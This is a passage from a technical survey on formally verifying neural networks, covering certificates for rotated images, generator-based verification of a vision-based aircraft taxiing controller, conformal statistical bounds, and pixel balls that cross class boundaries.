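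*Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepG, a system that builds such sets. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) introduced Super-DeepG, a rebuilt version that runs on graphics processors (GPUs). The Super-DeepG team, from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, eventually wants to verify networks that detect runways during landing, but so far the method covers only classifiers.

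### The curve of rotated pictures

To rotate a stored picture by an angle θ, a program works backwards. For each pixel of the new picture, it turns the pixel's position back by θ and looks up the brightness at that point in the original. The point usually falls between pixels, so the program takes a weighted average of the four nearest ones, in which closer pixels count for more. This is bilinear interpolation. The value of the pixel at position (i, j) is therefore

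p(θ) = I(R_θ⁻¹(i, j))

where R_θ⁻¹ is the backward rotation and I is the interpolation.

Each picture in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so it is a point in 784-dimensional space. As the rotation angle increases, this point traces a curve. The formula gives any single point on the curve, but there are infinitely many points. The curve also bends, because the backward rotation contains sines and cosines and the interpolation multiplies coordinates together. Its direction can change abruptly when a looked-up position crosses from one group of four pixels into the next. The certifiers in the previous section start from flat-sided shapes, none of which matches the curve exactly. Cohen and colleagues therefore treat the exact set as intractable and use an over-approximation.

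Checking a list of angles avoids this difficulty but proves less. Balunović and colleagues mention earlier work that allowed only a finite number of transformed pictures, so a program could run the network on all of them. This is a proof if those pictures make up the whole intended set. If the set is a whole range of angles, the label could still change between two angles on the list, as it did between the evenly spaced inputs to the two-neuron network.

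### Fitting lines to sampled angles

DeepG encloses each pixel's value between two straight lines, which are functions of the rotation angle θ. It first samples angles and computes the pixel's value at each one. It then solves a linear program to find the lower line, Aθ + B, that stays at or below all the sampled values with the smallest average gap. It finds the upper line in the same way, but requires it to stay at or above the sampled values.

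Balunović and colleagues give an example using one pixel of an MNIST digit, for rotation angles φ from 0 to π/4 radians (45 degrees). At the sampled angles 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, the pixel's values are 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. The best line under these five points is 1.07 − 0.90φ, which touches the samples at 0.1 and 0.7.

This line is not a valid lower bound. At φ = 0 it gives 1.07, but no pixel can be brighter than 1. A set built from it would leave out the original, unrotated image, so a certificate for that set would not cover that image.

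Super-DeepG finds the same kind of line without a linear program. The best line always touches at least one sample, because a line strictly below every sample could be raised a little to shrink the average gap. Super-DeepG tries each sample as the touching point, finds the slopes that keep the line under the other samples, and picks the best one. It then keeps the best of these lines. A GPU can do this for all pixels at once.

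The slope formula printed in the paper appears to have its two cases swapped. For the touching point at 0.1 in the example, it requires samples at smaller angles, and there are none. Such a mistake would not make the final set unsound, because the correction that follows works for any line. A worse line only needs a larger correction. Cohen and colleagues' experiments show that the fitting step still makes the bounds much tighter. Sampling more than ten angles brought no major improvement.

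### Shifting the lines by a margin

The correction uses the residual, which is the pixel's true value minus the value of the fitted line:

r(θ) = p(θ) − Aθ − B

Wherever r is negative, the line lies above the pixel's true value, so the bound is wrong. To fix it, the program has to lower the line by at least the largest such error over the whole range of angles, including angles it never sampled.

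A Lipschitz constant L, here a limit on how much the residual can change per degree, makes this possible by the same argument as the proof from two runs in the previous section. Super-DeepG divides the range into N equal parts and computes the residual at the midpoint of each. Every angle in a part lies within (range)/(2N) of the midpoint, so the residual there can be lower than at the midpoint by at most

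L·(range)/(2N)

The program subtracts this margin from the lowest residual at any midpoint. It then adds the result, δ, which is zero or negative, to the line. The new line Aθ + B + δ is at or below the pixel's value at every angle.

With L = 0.5 per degree, a range of 6 degrees and N = 100, the margin is 0.5 × 6 / 200 = 0.015. Each part is 0.06 degrees wide, so every angle is within 0.03 degrees of the nearest midpoint, and over that distance the residual can fall by at most 0.015. The margin is about four levels on the usual scale of 256 grey levels.

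A rotation has a known formula and only one input, so a useful value of L is much easier to obtain here than for a large network. Shifting an image both horizontally and vertically takes two inputs, so the program needs N² parts instead of N, and the margin has one term for each direction.

DeepG repeatedly splits the part with the worst bound until the remaining uncertainty is below a tolerance ε. For the example pixel, it finds a violation of 0.08 with a tolerance of 0.02, so it lowers the line by 0.10, to 0.97 − 0.90φ. Super-DeepG's equal parts may need more evaluations, but a GPU can run them all in one pass.

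Leaving out the tolerance ε would make the bound unsound. Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, use a similar search in their method, PWL. The search finds a violation ξ and guarantees that the true maximum is at most ξ + ε, so the bound has to move by ξ + ε. Their pseudocode returns only ξ. A program that moved the bound by ξ alone could exclude real rotated images, but Batten and colleagues describe the pseudocode as simplified, and their own program may add the tolerance elsewhere.

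### Whether the constant is a proven bound

The margin is only as reliable as L. If someone estimated L from the steepest change between neighbouring samples, the true change could be steeper somewhere between those samples, and the certificate would again depend on which angles the program checked.

DeepG avoids this by computing the derivative with interval arithmetic, which returns a range that contains the derivative at every angle. The corners in the curve, where the derivative does not exist, must be handled separately. Batten and colleagues prove that the steepest slope at all other points is a valid Lipschitz constant, and they bound it by treating each group of four pixels separately and taking the extremes. Super-DeepG reuses their program for this step.

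The description of the experiments is less clear. Cohen and colleagues choose N using what they call an upper bound, the largest value "observed across all pixels in the test images". They probably computed a proven bound for each pixel of each test image and took the largest, which would be valid for the images they tested. If "observed" instead means the steepest change seen at sampled angles, the value is not a proven bound. In either case, they report calculating the margin with a new bound for each part of the range, so the method as described gives a proof.

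The largest value for MNIST rotations is 29. The paper does not state the unit, but its values of N fit only if this is 29 per radian, or about 0.5 per degree. Combining 0.5 per degree with a range in radians would give a margin about 57 times too small, which could make the set unsound. Combining 29 per radian with a range in degrees would only make the set far too large.

A constant of 29 is plausible for the tested pictures but not safe for every possible picture, so a user who certifies a new one should recompute the bound. The corner pixels of an MNIST picture are 13.5 rows and 13.5 columns from the centre, and neighbouring pixels differ by at most 1, so no pixel can change faster than 27 per radian. The fitted line can be just as steep in the opposite direction, which gives a limit of 54 per radian for the residual.

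### What the extra pictures cost

Once the lines are valid, Super-DeepG treats the rotation as an extra first layer of the network, with the angle as its input. It then passes the bounds through the remaining layers with CROWN, one of the linear relaxation methods from the previous section. By the chain rule, a "holds" verdict is correct for every angle in the range if the slope bound, the margin and CROWN are all sound.

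The set also contains pictures that no rotation produces. At a given angle, the real rotated picture has one value for each pixel, but in the set, each pixel can vary between its two lines independently of the others. Interval bounds are looser still. They do not depend on the angle, so one picture can combine a pixel value from −3 degrees with another from +3 degrees. For MNIST rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction, Balunović and colleagues certified 87.8% of the correctly classified pictures with DeepG's lines and 7.1% with intervals, using the same network certifier and the same division of the range for both.

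Bounding each arithmetic operation of the transformation separately also loses precision, for the same reason as in the x + (−x) example. For shifts of up to a quarter of a pixel, this approach certified 14% of images even with linear bounds, while DeepG certified 90% by bounding the whole transformation at once.

A smaller margin also helps, up to a point. When Balunović and colleagues reduced the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.01 for rotations of up to 2 degrees combined with scaling of up to 5%, the certified share rose from 54.8% to 96.5% and computation took only a tenth of a second longer. A tolerance of 0.00001 with a hundred times as many samples raised the share only to 98.2% and took 46 seconds. Most of the gap that remains at that point comes from enclosing a curve between straight lines, which a smaller margin cannot fix.

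Splitting the range of angles into shorter pieces can fix it. Where the curve is smooth, the gap between it and a straight line shrinks with the square of the length of the piece, so going from 6 degrees to 1 degree reduces the gap by a factor of about 36. At corners the gap shrinks only in proportion to the length. Cohen and colleagues tested both lengths on the first 100 MNIST test pictures, for rotations of up to 30 degrees either way:

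| Method | Length of pieces | Certified | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepG | 6° | 86% | 48.38 |
| Super-DeepG | 6° | 86% | 1.14 |
| PWL | 6° | 91% | 28.3 |
| DeepG | 1° | 98% | 210.72 |
| Super-DeepG | 1° | 98% | 0.40 |

The network classified 98 of the 100 unrotated pictures correctly, so Super-DeepG could certify at most 98, and with 1-degree pieces it certified them all. The 12 pictures that it failed to certify with 6-degree pieces were therefore all false alarms. The shorter pieces also took less time, because Super-DeepG could use 10 sampled angles and 250 parts per piece instead of 1,000 and 14,500.

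The times in the table come from different machines. Cohen and colleagues ran Super-DeepG on a GPU and DeepG on a 20-core processor, because DeepG does not support GPUs. The speed-up of up to 526 times is therefore partly due to hardware. In *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022) measured 19 seconds for DeepG on their own machine, with the same certified share of 86%.

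The PWL figures are those published by Batten and colleagues, since Cohen and colleagues could not run the tool. PWL replaces each straight bound with two line segments, so the bound can bend with the curve. It also uses VENUS, a complete certifier based on mixed-integer programming. With VENUS and ordinary straight bounds, Batten and colleagues certified 89 of the 98 correctly classified pictures (90.8%). Therefore, of the five pictures that PWL gained over DeepG, three came from VENUS and the limits on pixel values that VENUS made it possible to add, and only two came from the two-segment bounds.

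Rotations of up to 30 degrees either way span 60 degrees, but Batten and colleagues write that they used ten pieces of 3 degrees, which would cover only 30. Cohen and colleagues list the pieces as 6 degrees long, which would cover the whole range. If the 3-degree figure is correct, the 91% refers to an easier problem.

Bent bounds help more when a single piece has to cover the whole range. On 50 MNIST pictures and a convolutional network, for rotations of up to 10 degrees, VENUS certified 20% with straight bounds and 48% with bent ones. On a smaller network, it reached a verdict for every picture. For one range of shearing, a transformation that slants the picture, it certified 20% and reported violations for 80% with straight bounds, compared with 26% and 74% with bent ones. At least three of the 50 pictures therefore changed from "violated" to "holds". The straight bounds had given the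 complete certifier too large a set, so the counterexamples it found for these pictures were real inputs on which the network failed, but not sheared versions of the original.

Yang and colleagues took a different approach with their method FGV (Fast Geometric Verifier). It uses interval bounds, whose low cost lets it divide the range into a huge number of tiny pieces. Cohen and colleagues compared it with Super-DeepG on CIFAR-10 pictures rotated by up to 10 degrees either way:

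| Method | Length of pieces | Certified | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGV | 0.002° | 6% | 0.57 |
| FGV | 0.0002° | 19% | 5.39 |
| FGV | 0.00002° | 23% | 44.40 |
| FGV | 0.000002° | 23% | 443.00 |
| Super-DeepG | 1° | 65% | 1.90 |

Balunović and colleagues included randomly rotated pictures when they trained the network, but they did not train it to have tight interval bounds under rotation. Cohen and colleagues' description of the network as having no geometric training therefore needs some qualification.

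Most of FGV's failures here are false alarms. Super-DeepG proved 65 of the 100 pictures robust, so FGV failed to certify at least 42 robust pictures. Super-DeepG has little room to improve. In the original experiment on CIFAR-10 rotations, Balunović and colleagues certified 87.8% of the correctly classified pictures and found a misclassified rotation for another 10.8%, leaving 1.4% undecided.

Cohen and colleagues do not explain why FGV stops improving. In exact arithmetic, interval bounds approach the network's true scores as the pieces shrink, so FGV should eventually certify every picture whose margin stays clearly above zero. But it may need far smaller pieces, and at 0.000002 degrees the two ends of a piece are so close together that their difference is near the limit of 32-bit precision, so rounding may be part of the cause.

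Training can make up for loose bounds, as it did in the previous section. Yang and colleagues trained an MNIST network using FGV's bounds, and FGV then certified 94.2% of 10,000 test pictures for rotations of up to 30 degrees. Super-DeepG certified 94.3% on the same network but took 0.17 seconds per picture, compared with FGV's 0.002. On a CIFAR-10 network trained the same way, the two methods were about equally fast and each certified about 63%. FGV is a good choice if the network can be retrained, but Super-DeepG is better suited to an existing network.

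Even Super-DeepG certifies far fewer pictures on harder problems. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs with 200 classes, it certified 18% of the pictures for rotations of up to 5 degrees, using a network that classified 59% of the unrotated pictures correctly. FGV reached 10% and then ran out of memory. These results don't show how many of the uncertified pictures were false alarms.

All four methods give deterministic guarantees. There are also faster probabilistic methods for rotations, but Yang and colleagues point out that these methods can occasionally certify a region that contains a misclassified picture.

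### What a rotation certificate assumes

A certificate from any of these methods covers the images that the rotation formula produces. It covers the images a tilted camera would record only to the extent that the formula describes the camera accurately.

One assumption is that pictures are rotated with bilinear interpolation. A different method produces a different curve, which the certified set may not contain. Balunović and colleagues note that their approach also works with other interpolation methods, but each one needs its own slope bound. Nearest-neighbour interpolation, which copies the closest pixel, has no such bound because pixel values jump as the angle changes. Even a program that uses bilinear interpolation may round pixels to whole grey levels when it saves the file. This moves each pixel by up to 0.002, so the saved picture usually lies slightly off the curve. Widening the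 bounds by 0.002 would cover it.

Interpolation also means that certificates for small rotations cannot simply be added together. Suppose a user rotates a picture by 5 degrees, saves it, and certifies the saved picture for rotations of up to 5 degrees in either direction. The certificate need not cover the original, because each rotation blurs the picture a little, so turning the saved picture back by 5 degrees does not quite recover the original.

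DeepG and FGV also assume a value for the corners of a rotated square picture, which have no source in the original. By default they fill the corners with black, which suits MNIST because its backgrounds are black. Yang and colleagues explain how to use other fillings, such as repeating the border pixels, but no filling can supply the part of the scene that a real camera would record there.

The most restrictive assumption is that the camera only rolls around its line of sight. If it tilts up or down (pitch) or turns sideways (yaw), the perspective changes, and rotating the flat picture does not reproduce the effect. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) extends Lipschitz-based bounds to such changes. For angles between 0 and 5 degrees on an MNIST network, it reports 61% of cases robust for roll, 25% for yaw and 5% for pitch. On CIFAR-10 the figures are 69%,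 7% and 10%. For a network that recognises German traffic signs, it could not certify any cases for roll, yaw or pitch, though many of those runs hit the time limit. Some of the uncertified cases may be robust, with bounds too loose to prove it, but a certificate for flat rotation still gives little assurance about a camera that can also pitch and yaw.

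## Runway images from a generator: a set that may miss real inputs

A certifier can use the formula for rotation to build a set that provably contains every rotated version of a picture. But no formula describes every picture that a camera on an aircraft's wing might take, because the view depends on the light, the weather and the skid marks on the runway as well as the aircraft's position. According to *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024), researchers have no established way to model such a range of images mathematically.

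In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) used a neural network that generates runway images in place of the missing formula. They proved that, from most starting states, a controller keeps an aircraft on the runway for every image the generator can produce. Nobody has proved that those images include every image the camera would record.

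### Joining the generator to the controller

The controller steers a Cessna 208B taxiing at 5 metres per second. A network looks at a picture from the wing camera and estimates two quantities: the crosstrack position p, which is how many metres the aircraft is to one side of the centreline, and the heading error θ, which is how many degrees it points away from the runway's direction. A simple rule turns these estimates into a steering angle:

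φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

If the aircraft is 5 metres to one side of the centreline and points straight ahead, correct estimates give a steering angle of −3.7 degrees, which steers it back towards the centreline. If the network's position estimate is off by 1 metre, the steering angle is off by 0.74 degrees.

Katz and colleagues wanted to prove that the aircraft never leaves the runway and that it moves towards the centre. Both properties concern positions and angles, but the network's input is a greyscale image of 8 × 16 pixels, or 128 numbers. The usual proof methods divide the input space into cells. Splitting each pixel's range in two would already give 2^128 cells, and someone would still have to define which cells contain images that look like a runway.

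The generator avoids both problems. Its four inputs are p, θ and two latent variables, which are numbers with no fixed meaning that let it produce different images for the same state. Katz and colleagues intended the latent variables to capture what changes as the aircraft moves along the runway, such as whether a centreline dash is in view. The generator outputs an 8 × 16 image, which is what the controller takes as input, so they joined the two networks into one with four inputs.

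The generator was trained on 10,000 images from the flight simulator X-Plane 11 as part of a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, the generator learns to produce images that a second network, the discriminator, cannot distinguish from real ones. The training images show positions up to 11 metres to either side and headings up to 30 degrees either way, all on a 200-metre stretch of a single runway.

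Most certifiers cannot handle this first generator's design, so Katz and colleagues also trained smaller ReLU networks to do the same job. The "supervised" version learned to copy the first generator's images. The "adversarial" version learned from the discriminator alone and produced only views between the dashes, an instance of a common failure called mode collapse. Katz and colleagues used the supervised version for the proof.

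### What the proof covers

Katz and colleagues divided the possible positions and headings into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells. If the grid spans the same range as the training images, each cell is about 17 centimetres by half a degree. For each cell, a certifier used linear relaxation and branch and bound to find the smallest and largest steering angles the joined network can produce, for any state in the cell and any values of the latent variables. They then used these bounds and the equations of motion to find every cell the aircraft could reach in the next step.

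A cell is safe if no sequence of such steps leads off the runway. The method counts a whole cell as reachable if the aircraft could reach any part of it, so it is sound for the generated images but not complete. If the aircraft starts anywhere on the runway with a reasonably small heading error, it provably stays on the runway. The result is inconclusive for cells near the edge where the aircraft points outward, and the aircraft probably does leave the runway from many of them.

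For the other property, the analysis started from every state within 10 metres of the centreline and 10 degrees of the right heading. The set of reachable states shrank to a small region near the centre after 16 seconds and stayed there. This result does not imply the first property, because an aircraft that starts at the runway's edge pointing outward must briefly leave the runway.

Both proofs hold only for images the generator can produce. This set may miss real images and include unrealistic ones, so both false certificates and false alarms are possible.

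Katz and colleagues had to weigh these two errors against each other. They found early on that the generator often produced unrealistic images near the limits of the latent variables, so they cut the range of each variable from ±1 to ±0.8. This removed 36% of the possible pairs of latent values. The cut probably reduced false alarms, but it also excluded from the examined set any real image that only the removed values could reproduce.

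The 2021 paper left other weather and times of day for future work. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) renders the same taxiing task in the morning, evening and night, under clear and overcast skies, and searches for images that cause the aircraft to leave the runway. The 2021 certificate covers a night image only if the generator can produce it.

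The choice of generator can change the result considerably. Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, had already joined generators of handwritten digits to classifiers, though they estimated error rates by sampling. One of their classifiers was correct on 99.8% of ordinary test images and 98.9% of images from a generator trained on ordinary digits. It was correct on only 92.8% of images from a generator whose training data also included rotated, slanted and shifted digits. A guarantee based on the first generator would have given little assurance about rotated, slanted or shifted digits.

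### Measuring how close the generated images come

To measure how well the generator covers the real images, Katz and colleagues took each training image o, with its state s, and calculated the distance to the nearest image that the generator G can produce for that state:

d(o) = min over z of ‖o − G(z, s)‖

Here z stands for the two latent variables, and the distance is Euclidean. The recall at a distance r is the share of training images for which d(o) is at most r. A distance of 1 is equivalent to changing one pixel from white to black, although the difference is usually spread over the whole image.

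Recall depends on r, so each generator has a recall curve instead of a single value. The supervised generator's distances are smaller and closer together than the adversarial generator's, so it covers the training images better. Its worst match, for a state near the edge of the range, has the runway's edge line at a slightly wrong angle. The adversarial generator's worst match is missing large parts of the centreline dash.

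Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, later measured the supervised generator on held-out images and found a root-mean-square error of 0.0407 per pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this corresponds to a typical Euclidean distance of 0.0407 × √128, or about 0.46. This distance does not measure recall, but it gives a rough idea of the scale of the generator's error.

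Small distances are good evidence that the generator has learned what runway images look like, but they don't show that the examined set contains the real images. If the distance for an image is above zero, the generator cannot reproduce that image exactly for its state, so the set does not contain it. Katz and colleagues expected this, which is why they measured distances instead of counting exact matches.

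A real camera image is unlikely to match a generated one exactly, because the generator has only four inputs. Its images form a surface of at most four dimensions in a 128-dimensional space, and such a surface has no volume. Even if a noiseless camera image lay exactly on the surface, a little random noise in each pixel would almost certainly move it off the surface.

Neural networks often behave differently on similar images, so a proof about the generated images may not hold for real images close to them. Katz and colleagues mention that the study that first trained a network for this taxiing task found sequences of noise disturbances that could steer the aircraft off the runway.

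Recall also uses the generator's training images, so it may overstate the coverage. Held-out images would remove this bias, but if they came from the same stretch of runway, they still wouldn't show what the generator misses elsewhere.

### Widening the set, and what it costs

A proven limit on the distance between real and generated images would restore soundness. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, write this condition as

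sup over s, ω of inf over z of ‖h(s, ω) − g(s, z)‖ ≤ ε

where h is the camera, g the generator, and ω stands for everything besides the state that affects the image, such as the lighting. In words, for every state and every environment, some generated image lies within ε of the real one.

If this holds, the certifier can examine every image within ε of a generated one, and this widened set includes the real image. By the chain rule, applied to one time step after another, the computed sets then contain the aircraft's whole trajectory. (The printed proof omits ε at one step, but the argument works once it is restored.)

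Ma and colleagues assume the condition without proving it. They suggest that meeting it in practice requires enough training data and a sufficiently flexible generator. Recall distances can refute a proposed ε, because one real image further away than ε is enough, but no finite number of closer images can prove it. A proof would need a mathematical description of the camera and the scene, and the generator was used because there was no such description.

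Even a proven ε could be too large to be useful. With ε = 1 in Euclidean distance, the widened set would include images with any one pixel switched from white to black. In an 8 × 16 image, that might erase much of a centreline dash, so failures on such images could be false alarms. If a certifier encloses the widened set in a box, it must let every pixel vary by up to 1, so the box contains every possible image.

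Widening also adds 128 pixel variables to the generator's four inputs. Katz and colleagues relied on splitting the input range, which works well with four inputs but is impractical with 132.

Some later work instead tries to shrink the examined set. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that latent variables harm certification. Because these variables have no physical meaning, researchers choose wide ranges for them, and the generator produces many images that the camera never would. Their generator has no latent variables, so it produces exactly one image for each state. On four control tasks, its bounds on how safely the system behaves were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than those from a GAN.

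Part of this gain comes from leaving out real variation. If the camera can record two different images of the same state, a generator that produces one image per state must miss at least one of them. Geng, Li and colleagues train their generator so that the controller reacts to each generated image much as it would to the real one. Matching the controller's reaction may matter more than matching every pixel, but training reduces the average difference and does not limit the largest.

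Akinwande and colleagues kept the latent variables but gave them physical meanings, such as lighting conditions. Their certificate therefore covers a stated range of conditions, provided that the generator renders those conditions correctly. They compared it with GANs on the taxiing task and on an emergency-braking task in a driving simulator. SSIM measures how similar two images are in structure, with 1 for identical images:

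| Task | Generator | Parameters | Error per pixel | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Supervised GAN | 232,000 | 0.0407 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | Physical latents | 231,000 | 0.0320 | 0.904 |
| Braking, greyscale | GAN | 430,000 | 0.1862 | 0.449 |
| Braking, greyscale | Physical latents | 30,000 | 0.1667 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | GAN | 3,860,000 | 0.1908 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour | Physical latents | 29,000 | 0.1181 | 0.823 |

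The greyscale braking task shows that a stronger certifier does little to improve coverage. An earlier method had left 3,868 of the task's 10,000 cells undecided. Akinwande and colleagues decided every cell, proving 6,536 safe and finding an unsafe trajectory in each of the other 3,464, using 1,043 GPU-hours. But they used the GAN, whose images match the scene's average brightness but lose its structure. The answers are therefore complete for a set of images that look quite unlike the camera's. Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee relates even their better generator to the camera.

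Certifiers can also check whether a generator produces wrong images. A benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) uses a network that generates an image of the view from a car with an obstacle at a given distance. The task is to prove that a second network's estimate of the distance in the image matches the requested distance. A proof would show that the generated images are suitable according to the second network, which may be wrong. It would not show that the set contains any real images.

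### The embedding gap

The missing link between the camera and the certified set is an example of what Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, call the embedding gap. People state requirements about things in the world, such as aircraft and runways, but a certifier reasons about vectors of numbers. An embedding function e turns the things into vectors, the network f processes them, and another function u turns the output back into something meaningful. Cordeiro and colleagues divide the proof for a whole system into three parts:

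1. The network f has a certain property on vectors.
2. Any network with that property, combined with e and u, behaves correctly on the things those vectors represent.
3. Any component that behaves correctly in this way makes the whole system meet its requirement.

In the taxiing study, the certifier's bounds on the steering angle correspond roughly to part 1, and the analysis of the aircraft's motion corresponds to part 3. Part 2 would require a proof that the camera image of every relevant scene is in the certified set. Recall provides evidence for this but cannot prove it.

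The gap exists even for simple inputs. Suppose a program encodes "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1. Restricting each input to those two values makes certification much slower, so certifiers usually allow the whole range from 0 to 1. The certifier may then return a counterexample at 0.97, which means neither yes nor no. Because this larger set contains every real input, the only errors it introduces are false alarms.

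Programming languages can help when someone can write e down. *Vehicle* (2024) introduces a language in which users state their requirement in real-world terms, together with e and u, and a compiler translates it into questions for a certifier. This works for steps such as converting metres into scaled numbers, where a mistake in a hand-written translation could easily go unnoticed, but it doesn't provide a formula for a camera.

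For simple scenes, people can write a formula for the camera. *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* (Yang and Rinard, 2019) defines the possible inputs as all those that a specified observation process can produce from a specified set of world states. A certifier can then prove that its set contains all of these inputs, but this doesn't show that the description matches the real camera. Katz and colleagues object that complicated real scenes often have no such exact description.

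*NLP Verification* (2024) points out a further difficulty with text: the function that turns sentences into vectors cannot be run backwards, so nobody can work out directly which sentences a certified region contains.

### Statistical bounds

When a guarantee can't be proved for every image, statistics can sometimes bound how often it fails. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) model the perception network's output as the true value plus an error, and they bound the error statistically from recorded runs of the system. They do not use a generator or a set of images.

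The method, conformal prediction, is simple in its basic form. Record N runs, note the largest error in each, and sort these N numbers. The bound is the number at position

⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

If the next run comes from the same distribution, its largest error is equally likely to take any rank among the N + 1 runs, so it exceeds the bound with probability at most α. With 99 runs and α = 0.05, the bound is the 95th smallest error. With α = 0.01, it is the largest of the 99 errors, so a smaller α needs more runs. Limiting the failure probability to one in a million would take at least 999,999 runs.

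A standard method then computes every state the system could reach if its perception errors stay within the bound. The whole true trajectory stays inside these sets with probability at least 1 − α. To reduce false alarms, Geng, Waite and colleagues divide the state space into regions and calculate a separate bound for each, because errors often depend on the state. For example, a camera's image may blur at high speed. The regions share the total α, and the runs used to choose them should differ from those used to set the bounds, since reusing runs could make the bounds too optimistic.

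This guarantee covers the real sensor if the recorded runs include it, which none of the proofs about generators can do. But it applies only to runs like the recorded ones, so if those all took place on clear days, the bound does not apply in fog. The probability is also an average over the possible sets of recorded runs, so an unlucky set can give a bound that fails more often than α.

The same method could turn recall distances into a statistical value for ε. If ε is the 9,990th smallest of the distances from 9,999 held-out images to their nearest generated images, a new image from the same source would lie within ε of a generated one with probability at least 99.9%. This applies to one image at a time. Over 16 images, the chance that at least one lies further away could be as high as 1.6%. The controller may also steer the aircraft into states that were rare in the sample. Scoring whole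 runs, as Geng, Waite and colleagues do, avoids both problems. The certifier would still have to examine the widened set, which brings false alarms.

Ma and colleagues also give a statistical guarantee, but it covers the starting states. They draw N starting states at random and certify each one for all values of the latent variables. If V of them pass, then with probability at least 1 − δ, a random starting state is safe with probability at least

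V/N − √(ln(2/δ) / (2N))

For example, if all 1,000 sampled starting states pass and δ is 0.05, at least 95.7% of starting states are safe. More samples would bring this figure closer to 100%, but the result would still depend on the assumed ε, which these samples don't test.

Another approach is to check each input when it arrives. Bharadhwaj, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Auditing AI Models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications*, use a classifier that encodes a picture as a list of latent variables and then classifies the list. They certify a range for one variable at a time, such as one that tracks the angle of a face. When a new picture arrives, the user encodes it and checks whether that variable is within the certified range. Because the final stage receives only the latent variables, a picture whose variables all lie in a certified set is covered even if no generator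 could produce it.

The check that Bharadhwaj and colleagues describe is looser than this. Each certificate varies one latent variable around its values for one training picture and keeps the others fixed. The check tests only that one variable, using a range averaged over all the training pictures and widened by a standard deviation on either side. A new picture can therefore pass without lying in any certified set. A strict check would also require all the other variables to match those of a training picture exactly, and almost no new picture would pass it.

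## Pixel balls that contain images of a different class

A ball around a test image avoids the main weakness of a generated set because its definition specifies exactly which images it contains. However, if the radius ε is large enough, some of those images belong to a different class and should not get the same label as the test image.

### How a ball crosses a class boundary

With pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and ε = 0.4, every pixel in an image of a white handwritten 3 on a black background can change by up to 0.4. This is enough to draw grey strokes on the background, and two such strokes can close the gaps on the left of the 3, so that a person sees an 8. With ε = 0.5, every pixel of any image can move to 0.5, so all balls contain the same uniformly grey picture. A network gives this picture only one label, which can't match the label of every ball's centre when the centres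 belong to different classes.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define the size of the smallest change that alters the correct label y of an image x:

ε\*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : O(x + Δ) is neither y nor ⊥ }

O is the label people would give, and ⊥ means they recognise no class. The ball around x contains an image of another class once ε reaches ε\*(x).

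In the standard data sets, images of different classes generally lie further apart than the usual certification radii. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) lists the smallest ℓ∞ distance between two images of different classes as 0.88 for MNIST, 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for a set of traffic signs, using 10,000 images from each. The balls around the closest pair first touch at half these distances, or 0.44, 0.135 and 0.035. Beyond that radius, no sound certifier can certify both balls with their correct labels, because a shared image would need two labels. The usual radius for CIFAR-10 is smaller, at 8/255, or about 0.031. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) also found this separation, apart from a few noisy examples.

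The images that change class inside a ball, like the 3 with grey strokes, are therefore mostly absent from the data set. A network can give the same label to every image in a ball and still misclassify these images. Most MNIST pixels are close to pure black or white. If every pixel were exactly black or white, rounding each one to 0 or 1 would recover the original from any image in a ball with ε below 0.5. A network that rounded its input first would then be perfectly robust at ε = 0.4, but it would label the altered 3 as a 3 even though the image's class has changed.

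### Two consequences for certification

Suppose the ball around x contains an image x′ that people label y′ instead of y. If the network also labels x′ as y′, its label changes within the ball. A complete certifier with enough time must then report "violated", and it may return x′ as the counterexample even though the network classified x′ correctly.

Because the ball contains images with different correct labels, no network can be both constant and correct on it. If the certifier is sound and returns "holds", the network assigns the label y to every image in the ball, including x′, whose correct label is y′. The certificate therefore proves that the network is wrong at x′.

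The certifier is still sound in both cases. The mistake is in requiring a constant label across the ball when the correct label changes within it. A more precise certifier cannot help, because the images of a different class belong to the ball by definition, whereas the extra images in an approximated set of rotated pictures come from the approximation.

### Sorting a certifier's counterexamples

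Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, measured how often counterexamples look justified to an expert. The expert may give an image several labels, such as both 0 and 6. A counterexample is visually justified if the network's label is among the expert's labels, and genuine otherwise.

They ran α,β-CROWN, a leading certifier that combines linear relaxation with branch and bound, on about 1,000 test images for each network and radius. Because people could not review thousands of counterexamples, they mostly used other networks in place of the expert. They counted a label as reasonable if at least three of nine networks predicted it for MNIST, or at least four of 13 for CIFAR-10.

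| Network | Radius | Visually justified | Genuine | Certified | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers | 0.03 | 48 | 647 | 294 | 4 |
| MNIST, 2 layers | 0.05 | 49 | 832 | 96 | 16 |
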